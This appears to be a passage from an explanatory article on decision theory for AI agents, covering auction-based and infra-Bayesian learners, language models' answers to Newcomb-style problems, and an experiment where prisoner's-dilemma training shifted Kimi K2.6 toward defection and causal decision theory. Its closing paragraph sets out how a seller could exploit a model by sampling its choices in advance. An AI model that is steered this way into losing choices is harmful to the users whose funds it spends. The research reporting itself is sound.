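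Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward therefore runs out of wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n, so that even one with a bad record is eventually tested again. These allowances limit the agent's total overestimation. With this formula, the limit is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or roughly 0.012 per round, and the per-round limit keeps shrinking.

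The same reasoning also protects the agent against losing offers in general. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward each time, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. Declining the original Adversarial Offer guarantees $0, so if purchases lose an average of 25 cents, the agent must eventually decline almost every time. The theorem also covers repeated rounds of the Opt-Out scenario, since the agent can refuse both the 20-cent fee and the boxes at no cost.

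This protection applies only to long-run averages. A seller who meets the agent once may still profit. Because the agent never stops testing, she may also make occasional sales forever. The agent also needs more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

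Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem and generally act as EDT recommends. They contrast this with minimising *regret*, the gap between the reward a learner got and the reward the better act would have yielded. In their version of the problem, an agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing yields ¼ + p/2, and two-boxing yields p/4 more. Always one-boxing yields 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. Always two-boxing yields 0.25 with no regret, so a learner that minimises regret gets the lowest possible reward.

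The theory is less definite when two such agents play each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate almost all the time, but they can also settle into other patterns in which each earns at least what it could guarantee itself.

### An infra-Bayesian agent

Another approach gives the agent a model of how the predictor responds to each policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent based on *infra-Bayesianism*. This theory separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from uncertainty that it can't, and handles the second kind by preparing for the worst case.

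The agent's beliefs are a set of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a reward function f at

λ · E[f] + b

where the expectation uses μ. In each round, the agent does three things:

1. For every policy on a finite list, it calculates the value under each evaluator and keeps the lowest.
2. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest, and draws an act from that policy.
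3. After an observation, it updates each evaluator. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards the possibilities that the observation rules out. This agent adds their expected reward to b, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy, which takes one box with probability p, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is then

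11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

The average payoff rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing averages $9 and always two-boxing averages $2. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent chose the best policy at each accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

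The agent one-boxed because it calculated each policy's value with the predictor's response included. It did not learn any of this, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Preparing for the worst case also made no difference, since the agent had no doubt about how the environment worked. But the worst-case rule that some causalists might adopt recommends two-boxing, because it compares acts while holding the prediction fixed.

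A separate experiment did involve learning, but no predictor. The agent chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner that assumed only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% were risky and the Bayesian learner knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore reduces regret when the alternative is a badly wrong prior, and increases it otherwise. So far, the method works only for small problems with a finite number of outcomes.

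### What language models say they would choose

A language model usually meets a predictor problem as a written description, with no record of earlier payoffs. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how models reason about such descriptions. The dataset, now called DTBench, contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

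In the 2024 study, models that scored higher on the capability questions and on general tests were more likely to favour one-boxing. The capability questions have since become too easy to separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Mistakes in reasoning are therefore unlikely to explain much of what the best models recommend in simple predictor problems.

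Informal tests on newer models are consistent with the 2024 study. In June 2025, the blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every major model tested chose one box. In early 2026, the LessWrong forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reported the same for seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.

The 2026 post also tested whether the models would change their answer if the opaque box held at most $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so even EDT recommends two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated the same expected values as DeepSeek but still chose one box. In the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered chose to smoke, which fits functional decision theory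 (FDT) better than the simplest reading of EDT. The post used only a few samples and prompted the models for "personal" answers, which may have affected the results.

More systematic sampling also suggests that current models favour FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers.

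### What language models do when payoffs follow

A model may endorse a theory without acting on it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* examines more than 200,000 decisions that seven leading models made in games. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their cooperation therefore depended on correlation rather than shared identity, as EDT would predict. But the models differed widely, and the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families.

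The Kimi experiment went further by training a model, Kimi K2.6, on the payoffs from a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

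This method rewards defection even though cooperation is better for the group. For example, if 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores −0.07 and each defector scores 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. As defection spreads, the average score falls from 1 towards 0. Training converged after 70 steps.

Kimi's stated opinions changed too. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, it said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training.

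The experimenters chose a simple set-up that would show the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large the effect would be in commercial training. A developer could also reward the team's total score, which would reinforce cooperation because two cooperators earn 2 points between them, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn 0.

A commenter on the post uses a Newcomb problem to explain why it matters whether training compares responses or whole models. In this problem, a model one-boxes with probability p and receives 10p, minus 1 if it takes one box. Among responses from the same model, those that two-box score higher, so standard training lowers p. If the trainer instead compares models with slightly different weights, a model with p = 0.6 averages 5.4 and one with p = 0.4 averages 3.6, so selection can favour one-boxing. To get a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma,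 each modified model would have to play against an identical copy.

None of these experiments with Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma tests exploitation. In Newcomb's problem, a model can miss a prize but can't lose money, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can't decline to play. The results therefore don't show whether Kimi's shift towards CDT would make it buy a box in the Adversarial Offer.

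Testing this would be straightforward, because the seller can run the same model on the same prompt beforehand. Suppose the model buys B1 in 80 of 100 trial runs and B2 in the other 20. If the seller then leaves B1 empty and puts $3 in B2, she will gain an average of 40 cents per sale, as long as the model keeps choosing at the same rates. To measure behaviour as well as opinion, testers would have to give the model a balance to spend, deduct its losses and repeat the offer.
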